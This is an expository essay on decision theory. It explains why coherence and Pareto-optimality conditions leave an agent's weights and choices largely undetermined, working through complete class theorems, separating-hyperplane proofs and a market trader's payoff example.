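# Why coherence and Pareto-optimality conditions do not fix an agent's behaviour

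## The question, and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Much of the subject consists of conditions that any well-behaved agent has to meet. Coherence conditions require an agent's choices or values to fit together but leave open what the agent wants. Pareto-optimality conditions, which go back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, forbid an agent to pass over an option that would be better in some respect and worse in none. In the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians proved that both kinds of condition have much the same consequence. An agent that meets them behaves as if it gave each possible state of the world a weight, gave each outcome a value, and chose the option with the highest weighted total. This is usually called expected utility maximisation.

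That result does not determine which weights and values an agent acts on. There are a great many possibilities, so the agent could behave in a great many ways. The conditions rule out some behaviour, but the open question is how much they still allow, and what someone has to add to determine a single course of action.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A is necessary for B if the falsity of A guarantees the falsity of B, and A is sufficient for B if the truth of A guarantees the truth of B. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, uses a lottery to show that a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. Nobody can win without a ticket, but most people who have one do not win. If we learn that Maria has no ticket, we can be certain that she will not win. How much we learn from her having one depends on the number of tickets. Her chances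 are good if there are two, but if there are ten million, knowing that she has a ticket tells us almost nothing about whether she will win.

Coherence conditions rule out some sets of preferences but do not select one from those that remain. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Offered a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to change it for pineapple, then accepts a free change to onion and another back to mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. Avoiding this kind of loss requires avoiding circular preferences, but six strict orderings of the three toppings do that, and the argument gives no reason to favour any one of them.

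A condition can be demanding and still be uninformative. With three toppings there are three pairs, and so eight possible patterns of preference between pairs, of which two are circles and six are orderings. With ten toppings there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3.6 million are orderings. An observer who knows that a diner's preferences contain no circles can therefore rule out all but about one pattern in ten million, but 3.6 million patterns remain.

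The general question is how much an observer can tell about what an agent will do from knowing that it must meet condition X.

### Worlds, policies and payoffs

A market trader has to load her van the night before, without knowing whether it will rain. Her decision involves two worlds, rain and sun. A world is one complete way things might be, in every respect that matters to the decision.

A policy is a full rule for what the agent does in every situation it may face. If the trader learns nothing before she loads, a policy is simply a choice of load. If she hears a forecast first, a policy has to include a load for each forecast, so three possible loads and two possible forecasts make nine policies, among them the perverse one of packing umbrellas only when the forecast is fine. Take the simpler case, with no forecast and three loads:

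| Policy | World 1 (rain) | World 2 (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| A: ice cream only | 1 | 10 |
| B: umbrellas only | 10 | 1 |
| C: some of each | 7 | 7 |

A payoff vector lists a policy's payoff in each world, so the vector for A is (1, 10). C earns more than the midpoint of A and B because the first few dozen sales are easy in any weather. The payoffs are utilities, which measure how good each result is by the agent's own standards, so larger is better. Statisticians usually minimize losses, as Kasy (2026) does in *Statistical decision theory*, while economists maximize utilities. Reversing the signs converts one convention to the other.

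A mixed policy is a random choice among other policies with stated probabilities. If the trader tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, she earns on average (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 in the rain and the same in the sun, so the payoff vector of the coin toss is (5.5, 5.5). In general, each entry in a mixed policy's payoff vector is the probability-weighted average of the corresponding entries for the policies it mixes.

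A policy is dominated when another available policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. C dominates the coin toss between A and B because C yields 7 in both worlds and the toss yields 5.5. A policy that no available policy dominates is Pareto optimal, which statisticians call admissible. Requiring Pareto optimality is appealing because, whatever the weather, the trader has no reason to toss the coin when she could load the van as in C.

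The entries of a payoff vector can stand for people or goals as well as worlds. Kasy maps statistics onto welfare economics, so that possible states of the world correspond to people, admissibility to Pareto efficiency, and prior probabilities to welfare weights, the importance a policy-maker attaches to each person. In that reading, A is a division that gives the first person 1 and the second 10. The entries can also stand for a single agent's goals, such as speed and safety. The arithmetic is the same in all three readings, but a reason for choosing particular weights in one may not carry over to another.

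### Three Pareto-optimal policies

None of A, B and C dominates another, because switching between any two makes the trader better off in one world and worse off in the other. If she moves from A to B, she gains 9 in the rain and loses 9 in the sun. From A to C, she gains 6 in the rain and loses 3 in the sun. From B to C, she loses 3 in the rain and gains 6 in the sun.

All three policies are still Pareto optimal when mixed policies are allowed. Only A earns 10 in the sun, so any mixture that gives some probability to B or C earns less than 10 there and cannot dominate A. The same argument applies to B in the rain. A policy that dominated C would need payoffs totalling more than 14 across sun and rain, but A and B each total 11 and C totals 14, so no mixture can total more than 14.

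The check on mixtures matters because a mixture can dominate a policy that no single policy dominates. *Complete Class*, an essay by abramdemski (2018) on the forum LessWrong, also uses the vectors (1, 10) and (10, 1), but its middle policy earns only (2, 2). Neither of the other two policies dominates the middle one, but a coin toss between them does, with an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world. If the middle policy earned (7, 7) instead, no mixture of the other two would dominate it.

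Infinitely many policies remain, not just three, because every mixture of A with C is Pareto optimal, and so is every mixture of B with C. (The rain payoff plus twice the sun payoff is 21 for A and C and 12 for B, so no policy can exceed 21, and every mixture of A and C reaches it.) The requirement rules out every mixture of A and B, but it still permits a van full of ice cream, a van full of umbrellas, and many policies in between.

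This example is not unusual. Kasy notes that there are in general many admissible decision functions, a decision function being a statistician's policy. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, finds it hard to disagree with keeping only admissible rules, but wonders how large a set that will leave. He also warns against assuming that an admissible rule dominates every inadmissible one. Suppose the trader has been using a poor load D, which earns (2, 2). C dominates D, so D is not Pareto optimal. A is Pareto optimal but does not dominate D, because in the rain A earns 1 and D earns 2. A trader who switches from D to A meets the Pareto-optimality condition but makes herself worse off in one of the two worlds.

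### Weights and expected utility

One way to get a full ranking is to attach weights to the worlds. Weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one, one number for each world. Given weights w₁ and w₂, a policy with payoff vector (x₁, x₂) scores

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

When the entries stand for worlds, the weights can naturally be read as probabilities, and the score is the policy's expected utility. A trader who thinks rain and sun equally likely scores A at 5.5, B at 5.5 and C at 7, so she loads some of each. If she gives rain a probability of 0.9, she scores A at 1.9, B at 9.1 and C at 7, and packs umbrellas. If she gives sun a probability of 0.9, ice cream scores highest. The weights determine her choice, and she has to get them from something other than Pareto optimality.

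The two ideas are linked by supporting weights, which are weights under which a given policy has the highest score, alone or tied. If the worlds and actions are finite in number and the agent may use mixed policies, every Pareto-optimal policy has supporting weights. The proof relies on the geometry of payoff vectors. Rougier states the result as an equivalence, in which a policy is admissible if and only if it scores best under some strictly positive weights. Having such weights guarantees that a policy is Pareto-optimal, but not that the agent following it will load umbrellas.

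### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Complaints that coherence "does not pin down" an agent can mean at least three different things, and they call for different responses.

The complaint may be that many policies meet the condition. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, so someone who knows only that the trader avoids dominated policies cannot predict what the trader will do or what will be in the van.

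Many weights may instead fit one policy. In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator named Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, then, leaving aside options too big for the budget, Robert's spending must look like that of someone with a consistent price per life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has nothing on offer in between. His choices then fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. An observer knows exactly what Robert does with the present options, but cannot tell whether he would buy a newly proposed machine that saves lives at $550,000 each. He would buy it if his price per life were $590,000, but not if it were $510,000. The same problem arises with the trader who picks C, since C scores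 best both under equal weights and under weights of 0.4 on rain and 0.6 on sun.

Robert may have no price in mind. He may just rearrange the budget until he can find no way to save another life, and Yudkowsky claims only that outsiders can view his behaviour as if he had a price. A commenter on abramdemski's essay, jessicata, generalises the point by observing that one can rationalise any Pareto-optimal outcome afterwards with a weighted sum, even if the sum did not produce it. Her example is Nash bargaining, a rule by which two parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose the entries in the table are the payoffs to two people who both get nothing if they fail to agree. The products are 10 for A, 10 for B and 49 for C, so the rule selects C. Equal weights would also select C, although the rule does not use them.

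Many descriptions also fit the same choices in every problem. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 9.2 (Yudkowsky's figure), or adding a million to each, leaves the agent's behaviour the same. The change is like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Under any weights, multiplying the utilities by 9.2 also multiplies the scores of A, B and C by 9.2, so their order cannot change. No new option can distinguish the two descriptions in the way that the $550,000 machine distinguished the two prices.

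Only the slack in policies and the slack in weights concern what the agent does. Utility functions are "not unique" in the sense that their units are a free choice, and this does not make coherent agents unpredictable. Other kinds of non-uniqueness can matter a great deal, since the difference between a price of $510,000 and one of $590,000 may decide whether a patient lives.

### Where the question arises

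Yudkowsky argues in his essay that expected utility should be the default way to think about good decisions, and about how a sufficiently advanced AI would look to people who could not catch it defeating itself. He says that many separate theorems support this structure and that its competitors have no comparable support. He also says explicitly that the theorem leaves open which things to value and how much. Others think that even the structure constrains less than it seems to. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the point, which it credits to Rohin Shah, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have a utility function that rates that history above every other. The trader with the poor load D has made a mistake if her payoffs are those in the table, but an observer who does not know her payoffs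 can always suppose that she likes driving a half-empty van. How much a coherence condition excludes therefore depends heavily on what the observer already knows about the agent's values.

The essay by abramdemski approaches the question through Pareto-optimality. It extends complete class theorems, which connect admissible policies with weights, from one agent facing several worlds to several people making one decision. The choice of weights doesn't much worry abramdemski. The theorem requires some prior, or some weight on each person, and further considerations can then favour evenly spread priors or egalitarian weights. That seems right, but those considerations have to come from outside the theorem.

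Another commenter there, cousin_it, had looked into a more general version some years earlier, in which agents have no probabilities, only utility functions over what happens in all possible worlds taken together. If two agents with utility functions U and V merge in a Pareto-optimal way, the merged agent must behave like an agent with the utility function aU + bV, for some numbers a and b. cousin_it adds that the theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b". If U is the first column of the table and V is the second, the merged agent chooses C when a equals b, and B when a is nine times b. In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, an essay that applies the same mathematics to one person with several competing values, a commenter defending the theorem likewise granted that it gives no guidance on the weights beyond ruling out negative ones.

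## How Pareto optimality yields a set of weights

We can plot each policy as a point, with the trader's rain payoff on one axis and her sun payoff on the other. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, we can draw a straight line through its point that separates the payoffs she can achieve from those that would be an improvement. The direction of that line gives a set of weights. With three worlds the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane, the counterpart of a plane in higher dimensions.

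### The separating-hyperplane proof

Suppose there are n worlds, and the agent can choose any of finitely many policies or any mixture of them. Let S be the set of payoff vectors the agent can achieve. For the trader, S is the filled triangle with corners A = (1, 10), B = (10, 1) and C = (7, 7).

S is convex, which means that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose one policy achieves x and another achieves y. An agent who follows the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t achieves tx + (1 − t)y. As t rises from 0 to 1, this vector passes through every point on the segment between y and x, so all of those points are achievable.

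Now take a Pareto-optimal policy with payoff vector x\*, and let Q be the set of all vectors that would dominate x\* if some policy achieved them. For C, Q is the quarter of the plane above and to the right of (7, 7), including its edges but not (7, 7) itself. Q is also convex, since any average of two improvements on x\* is an improvement on x\*. S and Q share no point, because a shared point would be the payoff vector of an available policy that dominates x\*. This is the only step of the proof that uses Pareto optimality.

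The separating hyperplane theorem applies to any two non-empty convex sets with no point in common. It guarantees that there are numbers p₁, …, pₙ, not all zero, such that

p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ p₁y₁ + … + pₙyₙ

for every x in S and every y in Q. If there is a gap between the two sets, we can find such numbers by joining the two closest points and cutting the segment between them at right angles. A point of either set on the wrong side of the cut would, by convexity, bring with it a pair of points closer than the closest pair, which is impossible. S and Q have no gap, because Q comes as near as we like to x\*. We therefore shift Q slightly upwards in every world, make the cut, and let the shift shrink to nothing. The cuts (or some sequence of them) then approach the hyperplane we want.

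The list (p₁, …, pₙ) is the hyperplane's normal vector, the direction at right angles to it. None of its entries can be negative. We can raise any one entry of a vector in Q as far as we like without leaving Q, so if p₁ were negative, we could raise y₁ until the right-hand side fell below the score of x\*. That would break the inequality, since x\* is in S.

Because Q contains vectors arbitrarily close to x\*, no vector in S has a higher p-weighted total than x\*. Dividing every pᵢ by their sum gives non-negative numbers that add up to one, without changing which vector scores highest. These numbers are supporting weights for x\*.

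For C, one separating line is the set of points whose two payoffs sum to 14, because A and B have smaller sums and every improvement on C has a larger one. The line's normal vector is (1, 1), which rescales to weights of one half each. Lines with slightly different slopes would also work.

### Why the proof needs mixed policies

Without mixtures, the available payoff vectors are separate points rather than a convex set, so the result can fail. In abramdemski's example with (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2), nothing dominates (2, 2) unless the agent can mix the other two, yet no weights make it the best option. For any weights that sum to 1, (2, 2) scores 2, while the scores of the other two add up to 11, so the better of them scores at least 5.5.

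Allowing mixtures restores the result because (2, 2) is then no longer Pareto-optimal. Choosing (1, 10) with probability t and (10, 1) otherwise yields (10 − 9t, 1 + 9t), which dominates (2, 2) for every t from 1/9 to 8/9. The fair coin is the case t = 1/2.

This reliance on chance devices is awkward for anyone who wants to use the theorem to show that agents should have probabilities, because the description of a mixed policy already includes probabilities. abramdemski sketches a way around this by making the coin part of the world. Each world splits into a sub-world where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails, and a mixed policy becomes an ordinary policy that responds to the coin. This also allows a derivation of the independence axiom, one of the usual assumptions behind expected utility. It says that if you prefer X to Y, you should prefer a coin toss between X and Z to the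 same toss between Y and Z. An agent who violates it could make a Pareto improvement by switching from Y to X in the heads sub-worlds and changing nothing in the tails sub-worlds.

### What the theorem guarantees

For every Pareto-optimal policy, there are weights under which no available policy scores higher. Different policies may need different weights. For example, no single set of weights gives both A and B the top score. They would have to tie, which happens only when rain and sun have equal weight, and then C scores 7 while A and B each score 5.5.

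As with Robert's hospital budget, the theorem doesn't show that the agent used any weights. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed the general theory, gives an example in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). A statistician sees two independent draws and has to decide whether each draw comes up 1 with probability 1/3 or with probability 2/3. She has no prior and only wants to minimise her worst-case chance of error. She can choose 1/3 after two zeros, choose 2/3 after two ones, and toss a fair coin after one of each. She will then be wrong a third of the time, whichever probability is correct. No rule has a lower average error when the two possibilities are weighted equally, so an observer could describe her as thinking them equally likely, although she has never assigned them probabilities. Wald proves that, under fairly weak conditions, every rule that minimises the worst-case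 loss fits some prior in this way.

The fitted weights may also change with the options. Suppose the trader always chooses the load with the best worst-case payoff, so she picks C at her usual market. At another market, her two options are worth (4, 4) and (3, 30). She picks (4, 4), which scores highest only if rain has a weight of at least 26/27. With that much weight on rain, she would have chosen the umbrellas at her usual market, because B would score about 9.7 and C only 7. She chooses a Pareto-optimal load at each market, but no single set of weights reproduces both choices.

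A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* uses this kind of case to argue that Pareto optimality gives nobody a reason to become an expected utility maximiser. To build a machine that maximises the right weighted sum, its designers would first have to find the policy they wanted by some other method, then read the weights off the slope of the boundary there. Maximising the sum would only lead them back to that policy. The reply in the discussion is that someone with probabilities for the possible menus can treat the whole procedure as one policy and ask whether it is Pareto optimal. If it is, the theorem supplies one set of weights for all the menus together. I think this reply is right for an agent that has those probabilities, but an agent may not have them.

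### From weights back to Pareto optimality

The converse is easier to prove, but it requires every weight to be strictly positive. Rougier sets it as an exercise in proof by contradiction in *HW4, Theory of Inference 2016/7*. Suppose a policy has the highest weighted total under strictly positive weights, but a second policy dominates it. The second policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Since that world has a positive weight, the second policy has a higher weighted total, which is a contradiction.

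The argument fails if some weights are zero. Suppose the trader can also load umbrellas and forget to plug in the freezer, which earns (10, 0). B dominates this policy because it earns the same in the rain and 1 instead of 0 in the sun. But with all the weight on rain, both policies tie for the highest score, 10. Supporting weights are therefore necessary for Pareto optimality, but they are sufficient only if none of them is zero.

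As Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, the policies that score highest under some non-negative weights include all the Pareto-optimal ones but may also include dominated ones. Requiring strictly positive weights excludes the dominated policies, but may also exclude some Pareto-optimal ones.

Nothing is missing when the agent mixes finitely many policies over finitely many worlds. To prove this, take a Pareto-optimal vector x\* and look for the achievable vector with the largest total x₁ + … + xₙ among those that are at least as good as x\* in every world. The answer is x\* itself, since anything with a larger total would dominate it. This is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and finitely many linear constraints. The duality theorem for linear programmes then supplies numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, such that x\* maximises

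(1 + λ₁)x₁ + … + (1 + λₙ)xₙ

over all achievable vectors. Each coefficient is at least 1, so every weight is still positive after rescaling. B, for example, fits a weight of 1 on rain, but it also fits a weight of 0.9 on rain and 0.1 on sun. Che and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a more general class of problems whose achievable sets have flat faces and sharp corners.

### Infinitely many actions

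In the first version of the theorem, abramdemski claimed an exact match between Pareto-optimal policies and strictly positive priors. Jessica Taylor, commenting as jessicata, replied with a counterexample. Someone announces a probability p that a coin will land heads and is penalised by the squared error, which is (1 − p)² for heads and p² for tails. (The comment swaps the two penalties, but the argument works only in this order.) With heads and tails as the two worlds, the payoff vector is (−(1 − p)², −p²).

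Always announcing p = 0 gives a payoff of (−1, 0). No other policy dominates it, because any policy that sometimes announces a higher number has a negative expected payoff in tails. Suppose heads has a positive weight w. The expected penalty is then w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p², which is lowest when p equals w, so p = 0 is the best announcement only if heads has a weight of exactly zero. If w is 0.01, for example, the expected penalty is 0.01 for announcing 0 and 0.0099 for announcing 0.01.

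The announcer can gain in one world while losing far less in the other. Moving from p = 0 to p = 0.01 gains 0.0199 in heads and loses 0.0001 in tails, a ratio of 199 to 1. Moving only to p = 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,999 to 1, and the ratio grows without limit as the move shrinks. So for any positive weight on heads, some move away from p = 0 raises the weighted sum. If the rules allowed only whole percentages, the smallest move would be to p = 0.01, and any positive weight on heads up to 1/200 would support p = 0. On a graph, the finite set of actions has a corner at p = 0, where the supporting line can tilt, while the infinite set has a smooth curve that allows only one line there.

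In response, abramdemski conceded that the separating hyperplane theorem gives only "less than or equal to" where the proof had assumed "less than", and edited the essay. The linear programming argument proves that the exact match still holds for finite sets of actions, which he suspected but did not know how to show.

In the infinite case, also admitting limits would cover every Pareto-optimal vector, but with three or more worlds it would let in some dominated vectors too. The announcement p = 0, for example, is the limit of the announcements that fit smaller and smaller weights on heads. Che and colleagues credit Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell with a 1953 proof that every Pareto-optimal vector is a limit of vectors with strictly positive supporting weights. In Che and colleagues' example of a dominated limit, the achievable set includes an arc of a circle that ends at K = (0, 1, 0), and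 a point V = (0, 1, 1), which dominates K. The points on the arc near K all have positive supporting weights. For instance, (0.1, 0.995, 0) has weights in the proportions 0.1 to 0.995 to 0.004, which give it a score of about 1.000 against 0.999 for V. As the points approach K, the third weight has to shrink towards zero very quickly. At K it is zero, so the third world, the only one in which V is better than K, no longer counts towards the score.

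Che and colleagues replace the single set of weights with a series of rounds, each with its own weights. Each round keeps only the policies that score highest under its weights. They prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives some series of at most n rounds in which no weight is negative and the last round's weights are all positive. In the coin problem, a first round with all the weight on tails leaves only p = 0, which then survives any second round. In the trader's case, a first round with all the weight on rain leaves both B and the load with the unplugged freezer, along with mixtures of the two. A second round with equal weights then leaves only B.

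Another repair keeps a single set of weights but allows some of them to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) characterises the admissible procedures by priors that give every possible parameter value at least an infinitesimal weight. In the coin problem, an infinitesimal weight on heads makes p = 0 better than any other ordinary number, because the expected loss from moving to another ordinary p exceeds the infinitesimal expected gain.

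An infinite set of policies may contain no Pareto-optimal policy at all. Wald gives an example with a single world and an endless list of policies that lose 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each policy dominates the one before it, so every policy the agent could choose is dominated.

If the worlds form a continuum, even a prior spread over all of them can give each single world a weight of zero, so a gain in only one world would not change the average payoff. Wald deals with this by requiring payoffs to vary continuously from world to world and the prior to give positive weight to every open region. An improvement in one world then extends to its neighbours, which together have positive weight, so the average rises.

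### Wald's complete class theorem

In Wald's theory, the worlds are the possible probability distributions of the data, and the payoffs are expected losses with the sign reversed. A set of policies is a complete class if every available policy outside the set is dominated by one inside it. Wald credits the concept, and the first result about it, to the statistician Erich Lehmann. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that, under weak conditions, for any policy that fits no prior, some policy that fits a prior does at least as well in every world. Wald's book extends the theory to experiments in several stages and gives conditions under which the policies that fit some prior form a complete class.

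Wald's proof uses game theory. It starts with a policy that fits no prior and scores every policy by how much more it earns than this one in each world. The original policy scores zero everywhere, so the policy with the best worst-case score cannot score below zero in any world. Under the theorem's conditions, that policy fits some prior. It must score above zero in at least one world, because otherwise the original would fit the same prior. It therefore dominates the original.

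Wald did not take this as a reason to adopt a prior. He writes that in many statistical problems we cannot assume that a prior distribution exists, and that even when one does, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He discusses solutions based on priors mainly because of their role in the theorems. He also considers tests between two hypotheses. Those that fit some prior all divide the probability of the data under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, and accept the second if the ratio exceeds a threshold h. Neyman and Pearson had already shown that any such test with a finite, positive h is admissible, and Wald's theorem shows that a statistician loses nothing by considering only tests of this form. Neither result determines h, so the statistician still has to choose it. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*,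 later took up the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

### People, goods and values in place of worlds

The proof doesn't depend on the entries of a payoff vector being worlds, so economists and others have replaced worlds with other things. In the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, the members of a group replace them. Suppose that each member, and the group as a whole, has preferences over lotteries that an expected utility function can represent. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, and that it prefers one lottery to another whenever some member does and none has the opposite preference. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant, and the weights can all be positive.

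Harsanyi assumes that the group has a utility function. The hyperplane argument requires only that the group's choice be Pareto-optimal, but its conclusion is weaker because it gives weights for that choice alone.

Harsanyi's members also agree about the probabilities. abramdemski describes an extension by the researcher Andrew Critch to groups whose members disagree. In Critch's result, a Pareto-optimal group policy gives each member a starting weight, then multiplies it by the probability that member gave to what the group observes. If two members start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3, rain changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling them to sum to 1. The theorem determines how the weights change, but the group still has to choose the starting weights.

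The second welfare theorem of economics is that, under suitable conditions including convex preferences, competitive trading can produce any Pareto-optimal division of goods if someone first redistributes what people own. In the usual proof, each entry of a vector is a quantity of some good, so goods take the place of worlds and the normal vector is a list of prices. Zero weights are a problem here too, because standard versions of the theorem exclude divisions in which some people consume none of some goods. Che and colleagues extend the theorem to those divisions for a class of utility functions built from flat pieces. The prices depend on which division the planner wants, just as the trader's weights depend on which load she picks.

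*A fungibility theorem* replaces worlds with one person's competing values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. The essay credits the result to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. It starts with a set of policies and a number Vᵢ(π) for how well each policy π serves value i. It assumes that for any two policies π and ρ, and any t between 0 and 1, some available policy scores tVᵢ(π) + (1 − t)Vᵢ(ρ) on every value i. The main result is that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises c₁V₁ + … + cₙVₙ for some non-negative constants c₁, …, cₙ. At least one constant must be positive, because otherwise every policy would maximise the sum. The ratio of two constants is a rate of exchange, such as the amount of money for which the person should be willing to give up an hour of free time.

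The essay presents the theorem as a reason to become a maximiser, even without accepting axioms about preference. Someone whose policy maximises no such sum can switch to a policy that does and get more of some values without giving up any of the others. abramdemski favours complete class arguments for a similar reason. They give an agent a better policy to switch to, whereas arguments like the one about pizza toppings rely on a hypothetical opponent who takes the agent's money.

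But only some weighted sums give an improvement, and which ones do depends on the person's beliefs, because each Vᵢ is an expected value. According to an addendum to the essay, Wei Dai and other commenters pointed out that a policy that looks better on every value today may not have looked better yesterday. It is unclear from the essay whether the person should judge by current or earlier beliefs.

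## One policy with many weights, and one set of weights with many policies

Every Pareto-optimal load has at least one set of supporting weights, but it may have many. With two worlds, a single number describes them. Let p be the weight on rain, which leaves 1 − p for sun. The trader's three loads then score:

- A: p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p
- B: 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p
- C: 7p + 7(1 − p) = 7

A ties with C at p = 1/3, and B ties with C at p = 2/3. The trader therefore loads ice cream if p is below 1/3, umbrellas if it is above 2/3, and some of each in between. An observer who sees her choose C learns that p lies between 1/3 and 2/3, but not where.

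A commuter in Simon Fraser University's *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* faces a similar choice. Driving has a loss of 3 in the rain and 5 in the sun, cycling 8 and 0, and public transit 5 and 2. Cycling has the lowest expected loss if the probability of sun is above 0.6, driving if it is below 0.4, and transit in between. Seeing the commuter take transit therefore narrows the probability of sun to an interval 0.2 wide, compared with an interval 1/3 wide when the trader chooses C.

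The range is wider when the compromise is better. Suppose C earned c in both worlds, for some c between 5.5 and 10. It would then score best for p between (10 − c)/9 and (c − 1)/9, a range of width (2c − 11)/9. That is 1/9 if c is 6, 1/3 if c is 7, and 7/9 if c is 9. An observer therefore learns less about someone's weights from seeing them choose a better compromise, because people with very different weights would choose it too.

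### The normal cone

The same calculation works for any number of worlds. Take a policy with payoff vector x\*. Weights w₁, …, wₙ support it if every achievable vector x satisfies

w₁(x₁ − x\*₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x\*ₙ) ≤ 0.

We only need to check the unmixed policies, because a mixture's score is an average of theirs. C scores at least as well as A when −6w₁ + 3w₂ ≤ 0, and at least as well as B when 3w₁ − 6w₂ ≤ 0. Both conditions hold exactly when neither world's weight is more than twice the other's.

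The vectors that satisfy all the inequalities, whether or not their components sum to one, form the normal cone at x\*. At C, this cone is the wedge between the directions (1, 2) and (2, 1). The set is a cone because multiplying a vector by a positive number preserves the inequalities. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that only the relative proportions of the weights matter.

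The weights therefore don't have to sum to one. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), a paper on the automatic control of machines, fixes one weight at 1 and examines which values of the others support a given point. If we fix the sun weight at 1, rain weights from 1/2 to 2 support C. That set is no longer a cone, because doubling a rain weight of 1.5 gives 3, and at 3 the trader would load umbrellas rather than choose C.

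The normal cone can also contain vectors with negative entries. At A it includes (−1, 0), because no achievable policy earns less than A in the rain, so A is optimal for a trader who wants to minimise takings in the rain. We can exclude negative weights by assuming that the trader can throw away takings, which adds every payoff vector that is worse than an achievable one. Che and colleagues call the enlarged set the downward closure. They prove that it has the same Pareto-optimal points as the original set and that only non-negative weights can support any of its points.

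*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) approaches the matter from the other side, by dividing up the collection of all possible weights according to which payoff vector is optimal under them. For the trader, the division is as follows:

| Policy | Supporting values of p |
|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/3 |
| Mixtures of A and C | 1/3 only |
| C | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Mixtures of C and B | 2/3 only |
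| B | 2/3 to 1 |

The weights where one range meets the next are also those at which every point on some edge of the triangle of achievable payoffs is optimal. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm for multi-objective mixed integer linear programs* (2019) proves more generally that the corner points of such ranges correspond one-to-one with the flat faces of the frontier. The frontier is the set of achievable payoff vectors that no other dominates or, in this theorem, that no other beats in every entry at once.

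This gives a way to find all the corners of a frontier. We start with A and B, which tie at 5.5 under equal weights, then look for the best load under those weights and find C, which scores 7. We then do the same for A and C, which tie at p = 1/3, and for C and B, which tie at p = 2/3. No load scores higher than the tied pair in either case, so there are no more corners.

### Corners, flat stretches and smooth curves

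As abramdemski notes, a point on the frontier may have one separating line or several. C has several because it is a corner. The edge from A to C has slope −1/2 and the edge from C to B has slope −2, and a line through C can take any slope between these without cutting into the triangle. Each slope corresponds to a different value of p.

The midpoint of the edge from A to C is (4, 8.5). The only line that works there is the one along the edge, because any tilt puts either A or C on the wrong side. Every other point on the edge between A and C has the same line, and so the same weights.

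On a smoothly curved frontier, each point has its own tangent line. The coin problem with the squared-error penalty has this kind of frontier, so announcing 0.4 is best only if the weight on heads is exactly 0.4. If the rules allow only whole percentages, 40% becomes a corner and is best for every weight from 0.395 to 0.405.

With three worlds, the possible weights fill a triangle instead of a line segment. Suppose the trader also has to plan for snow. She has one specialised load for each kind of weather, which earns 10 in that weather and 1 otherwise, and an all-round load that always earns 7. A specialised load scores 1 + 9w, where w is the weight on its weather, so the all-round load is best as long as no weight exceeds 2/3. This condition holds over two-thirds of the triangle's area, everywhere except a small piece at each corner. An observer who sees her choose the all-round load still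 has two weights to find. A bet on rain helps with one of them but leaves open how the remaining weight divides between sun and snow.

In general, if an agent can mix finitely many policies over n worlds, the dimension of a face of the frontier and the dimension of the set of weights that support its interior add up to n − 1, so a face that allows more variation in policy allows less variation in the weights. With three worlds, a corner is supported by a two-dimensional region of weights, an edge by a line segment, and a two-dimensional face by a single point.

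### Two traders who make the same choice and then differ

Suppose Ana gives rain a weight of 0.4 and Ben gives it 0.6. Ana scores A at 6.4, B at 4.6 and C at 7. Ben scores A at 4.6, B at 6.4 and C at 7. Both choose C and load some of each, so their vans look the same even though their weights differ.

Someone then offers each of them a separate choice between a sure payoff of 5 and a bet that pays 11 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The bet is worth 11p, which is more than 5 if p is above 5/11, or about 0.455. It is worth 4.4 to Ana, who takes the sure 5, and 6.6 to Ben, who takes the bet. We could not have predicted either choice from Pareto optimality, because neither (5, 5) nor (11, 0) dominates the other.

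We can distinguish any two agents with different weights in this way. If one gives rain a weight of p and the other a higher weight q, they will choose differently between a bet that pays 1 if it rains and a sure payoff halfway between p and q. The agent with the higher weight will take the bet, and the other will take the sure payoff. So unlike a change in the units of utility, a difference in weights always changes what the agents choose in some possible decision, though they may never face that decision.

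### Narrowing the range with further choices

Before the offer, the observer knew only that p was between 1/3 and 2/3. Ana refused the bet, so her p is between 1/3 and 5/11. Ben accepted it, so his is between 5/11 and 2/3. A bet with its threshold at the middle of the range halves the range whether the agent accepts or refuses.

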